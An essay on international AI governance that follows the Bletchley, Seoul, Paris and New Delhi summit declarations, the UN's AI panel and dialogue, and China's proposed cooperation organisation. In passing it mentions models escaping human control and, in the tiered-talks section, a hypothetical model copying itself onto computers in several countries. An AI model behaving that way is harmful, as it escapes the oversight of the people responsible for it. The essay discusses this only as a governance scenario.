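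HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the Paris statement's six priorities, which include avoiding market concentration, making AI "sustainable for people and the planet" and coordinating international governance. Safety is one of seven adjectives in the list's promise that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement also praises the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it adds no new ones on frontier models. It reaffirms the UN's plan, adopted in 2024, for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

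An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the language on global governance had deterred the Americans, The Wire reported. That account fits Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against "excessive regulation" and wanted governments to discuss AI's opportunities instead of its safety. Britain made almost the opposite complaint. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes the British explanation that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not "go far enough" on AI and national security.

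No single change would have satisfied both the American and British governments. Firmer language on governance would have increased American opposition, and adding the security content that Britain said it wanted might have lost the support of China, which had refused to sign the Seoul ministers' statement.

### Ninety countries in New Delhi

India delayed its declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had just over 70 when he announced the delay and hoped to pass 80, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries when the declaration was published. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, plus the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture.

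That list includes both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine. It also includes every country that signed at Bletchley in 2023 except Nigeria and Turkey, so 26 of the 28 governments that had warned of catastrophic harm accepted a text that omits the warning.

The consultancy DGA Group writes in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that outside pressure appears to have softened some provisions of the summit's declaration. It gives two examples. A proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, became the "Trusted AI Commons", and the word "inclusivity" is missing, although Prime Minister Modi had made it a central theme of his speech. The summit's working group was also called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

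India made these changes before the final rush for signatures. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from 10 February, eleven days before publication, matches the final text apart from spelling and punctuation. The extra day of persuasion brought in more countries without further rewriting.

The final declaration leaves out almost everything the Americans object to. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he complained of "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", of policies built on safety and speculative risks, and of global governance. The declaration does not mention the United Nations or use the words "climate", "equity", "safety" or "governance", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. This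 may be a concession to Washington, but India also had its own reasons to prefer a text about access and growth. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India write that the government did not push to include safety.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Brookings read the signature more hopefully, as a possible sign that Washington would accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules. Both readings are compatible with the text, which required nothing of the United States, so signing it did not show what the United States would do.

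Britain's signature is harder to explain. The declaration's only statement on national security is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and it leaves out global governance. If the objections Britain gave in Paris were its real reasons for refusing, it should have refused again. It may have been unwilling to sign without the Americans in 2025, or it may have thought that a text with so little in it was not worth a quarrel with India.

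China signed but hardly took part. DGA Group describes a small Chinese presence and a large American one. Lunar New Year fell during the summit week, which may explain some of the absences. DGA Group also found that biological weapons, hacking and loss of control came up often at side events but rarely in the leaders' public discussions.

### What survived from Bletchley to New Delhi

Singh and colleagues counted uses of the phrase "AI safety" in each summit's main text and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. A text can mention safety without committing anyone to anything, so the table instead follows five specific points through the texts open to the widest group at each summit.

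| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries signing | 28 | 27 | About 60 | 90 |
| Warns that frontier models could do severe harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions models escaping human control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plans safety tests for frontier models | Yes | Yes | No | Only a voluntary library of tools |
| Plans shared research on AI safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
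| Plans thresholds for severe risk | No | Yes | No | No |

All the commitments had been dropped by the Paris summit, although a count of phrases makes Paris look like a halfway point. New Delhi restored at most part of one commitment.

The host's choice of subject probably affected the summit texts at least as much as the number of countries involved, though four summits are too few to separate the causes. The number of signatories roughly doubled in Paris while the commitments disappeared, which seems to support the view that broader agreement weakens a text. But France also wanted a summit about a wider range of subjects, and the United States had changed government since Seoul. At Bletchley, China and 27 other countries agreed to a text that still warned of catastrophe. The United States did not sign in Paris, even though the commitments had been dropped.

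Companies' promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define unacceptable levels of risk and to withhold any model they could not keep below them. Zhipu agreed to set these thresholds at the same summit where the Chinese government would not. The 13 companies that signed in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. Neither promise would keep a dangerous model off the market, though the second has some value for safety because the safety institutes' joint tests had found weaker safeguards in languages other than English.

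### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Daily Tribune (2026) compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The comparison is a little generous, because governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries harder for them to disown later.

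The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies. Its first session was due in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution called for a non-binding summary by the two chairs and left any attempt at agreed conclusions until after a second session in New York in 2027. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) expressed hope that the Dialogue would supply the accountability missing from the New Delhi text by proposing compatible safety frameworks and criteria for testing. The Dialogue could make such proposals, but the Assembly gave it no means of making any government adopt them.

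The United States let the panel's founding resolution pass in 2025, but voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country opposed. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate said the panel went well beyond the UN's proper role.

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the American case in New Delhi later that month. He said AI policy should be local because it has to suit the needs of particular people. He argued that a focus on safety protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also accused the UN Dialogue, whose first session was due five months later, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

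He is partly right about established companies, since a large company can afford safety paperwork that would put a small one out of business. The argument for local policy works well for AI in schools or hospitals, but badly for an AI agent that breaks into computers in another country, because no rule in the victim's country could have stopped it. The American government evidently came to see this problem, since seven months later it agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It seems to object less to discussing danger with other governments than to doing so in a forum where it has one vote among 193.

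### China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China says the organisation would help countries develop AI together, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters.

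In November of that year the organisation was still a proposal without a charter, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proposal. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation set up by China. The outside contributors include academics from Britain, Germany and Moscow, but the writing group came entirely from organisations in China.

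The proposed organisation's published aims do not mention dangerous models, and a state could pursue all of them without testing any models. If the charter provided for equal votes and an independent staff, the organisation might give smaller countries some influence over China. But a secretariat in Shanghai that China paid for and staffed would mostly help China spread its own standards and products. A developing country might reasonably join in either case, because it needs computing power and training and has few other places to ask for them.

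### Whether a voice makes rules hold

Supporters of universal forums argue that states follow rules more readily when they have helped to write them. Zeng and colleagues cite a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 of the UN's 193 members in none. A country that had no say in a rule has little reason to spend money enforcing it. Weak enforcement in one country can affect all the others, since a criminal can run a downloaded model on computers wherever oversight is weakest.

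How much a country's refusal matters depends on the danger. Almost every country would need to cooperate to trace an attack through rented servers or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But companies in only a few countries build frontier models, and the United States and China are well ahead of the others. A rule about testing such models before release could work with a handful of signatories, but it would be of little use if either the United States or China refused to apply it, even if 90 countries signed.

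It is not yet clear whether states are more likely to follow AI safety rules they had a say in making, because the forums open to all states have not yet produced any such rules. Having a say does not guarantee that a state will continue to support the outcome. The United States could take part in the negotiations on the UN panel and did not block its creation, but six months later it voted against appointing the panel's members.

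Zeng and colleagues want to discourage such reversals by regularly assessing how far each country takes part and complies, and linking the results to its reputation. That might work on a middle-sized country that values good relations with its neighbours, but the American experience in 2026 suggests it would have little effect on the strongest country. The United States lost the vote on the panel by 115 votes and still signed a bilateral AI declaration with India the following week.

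The United States' isolated opposition to the UN bodies has not been much of a deterrent. The panel may give outside states information they can trust a little more than an American or Chinese report. At most two of its 40 members can be American and two Chinese, so neither country can easily control its findings.

### Influence and duplicated work

Critics of broad forums worry that ambitious states will use them to gain influence, and the report by Zeng and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Alongside sensible proposals for shared early warning and safety testing, Zeng and colleagues call for technology transfer to developing countries and the orderly flow of algorithms, computing power and data, and they criticise export controls as short-sighted. A forum that adopted this agenda would start with the same dispute over chips that caused the 2024 Geneva talks to fail. China would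 have more support than it had in Geneva, since many developing countries also want cheaper access to computing power.

But the United States pursued influence in New Delhi just as openly. Kratsios used his speech to promote American AI exports and announced new loans, a scheme to bring other countries' companies into the American supply chain, and a corps of technical volunteers. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, alongside the summit. A suspicious government has a reason to attend broad forums, because staying away would leave this competition to others.

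The complaint about duplication is easier to confirm. The scientific report that governments supported at Bletchley and the UN panel's annual report both review published research on AI. The first concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models and the second also covers benefits, but they must overlap a good deal. According to DGA Group, the European Union endorsed the New Delhi declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the declaration's projects because they repeated UN work. Zeng and colleagues themselves complain that the UN's AI work is scattered among its culture, telecommunications and human rights bodies and the secretary-general's technology envoy. They want a coordinating mechanism, and then a stronger UN platform that could eventually oversee binding conventions. They do not explain how a separate Chinese organisation would fit in.

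Duplication does most harm to small countries, which may have only one diplomat to cover every AI meeting. It also lets a government avoid an awkward subject by pointing to another forum, as Russia does when the General Assembly discusses autonomous weapons. But a country that rejects one forum may still sign a text in another. In February 2026 the United States rejected the UN panel and accepted the New Delhi text within about ten days. If other governments had relied on the UN alone, they would have had no broad text with an American signature.

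### Matching the talks to the danger

Zeng and colleagues' most practical idea is to divide talks into tiers according to how serious a risk is. Their report is dated November 2025, and they reposted it in November 2026, when Washington and Beijing were still working out their own dialogue. It would work within existing UN discussions:

1. The scientific panel helps to identify new risks from frontier AI, sort them by severity and give early warning.
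2. Technical experts deal with routine or manageable risks in regular exchanges.
3. Where a risk belongs to one field, specialised international and regional bodies join in.
4. Government representatives, and if necessary national leaders, take up highly sensitive risks and those that could spread across whole systems.

Under this scheme, experts would not need a minister's permission to discuss why two laboratories got different scores on the same test. Aviation bodies could discuss faulty AI in air traffic control. National leaders would deal with a model that was copying itself onto computers in several countries. The scheme would appeal to rival states mainly because their experts could keep meeting even if their leaders fell out, whereas no lower-level talks continued when the US–China dialogue of 2024 lapsed.

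The first step is the weakest because the panel reports once a year and has no power to inspect a company's models. It could rank general kinds of risk but could not say within hours how serious a new incident was. The report bases its tiers on the climate panel, which assesses a slow problem and has never had to alert a head of government urgently. Assessing an emergency would require a staffed office and rules for what it may see. Governments would also argue about how to classify risks. China might want chip restrictions ranked as a systemic risk, and the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members, would be unlikely to let them decide what its president must discuss.

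The tiers specify how senior the participants should be but not how many countries should attend, which may matter more for serious risks. A government that has lost control of a model might tell one rival which networks to disconnect, but it would be unlikely to tell 193 governments while those networks were still vulnerable. The United States and China could hold the lower-tier talks at the UN, since routine exchanges about testing reveal little, and keep the top tier bilateral.
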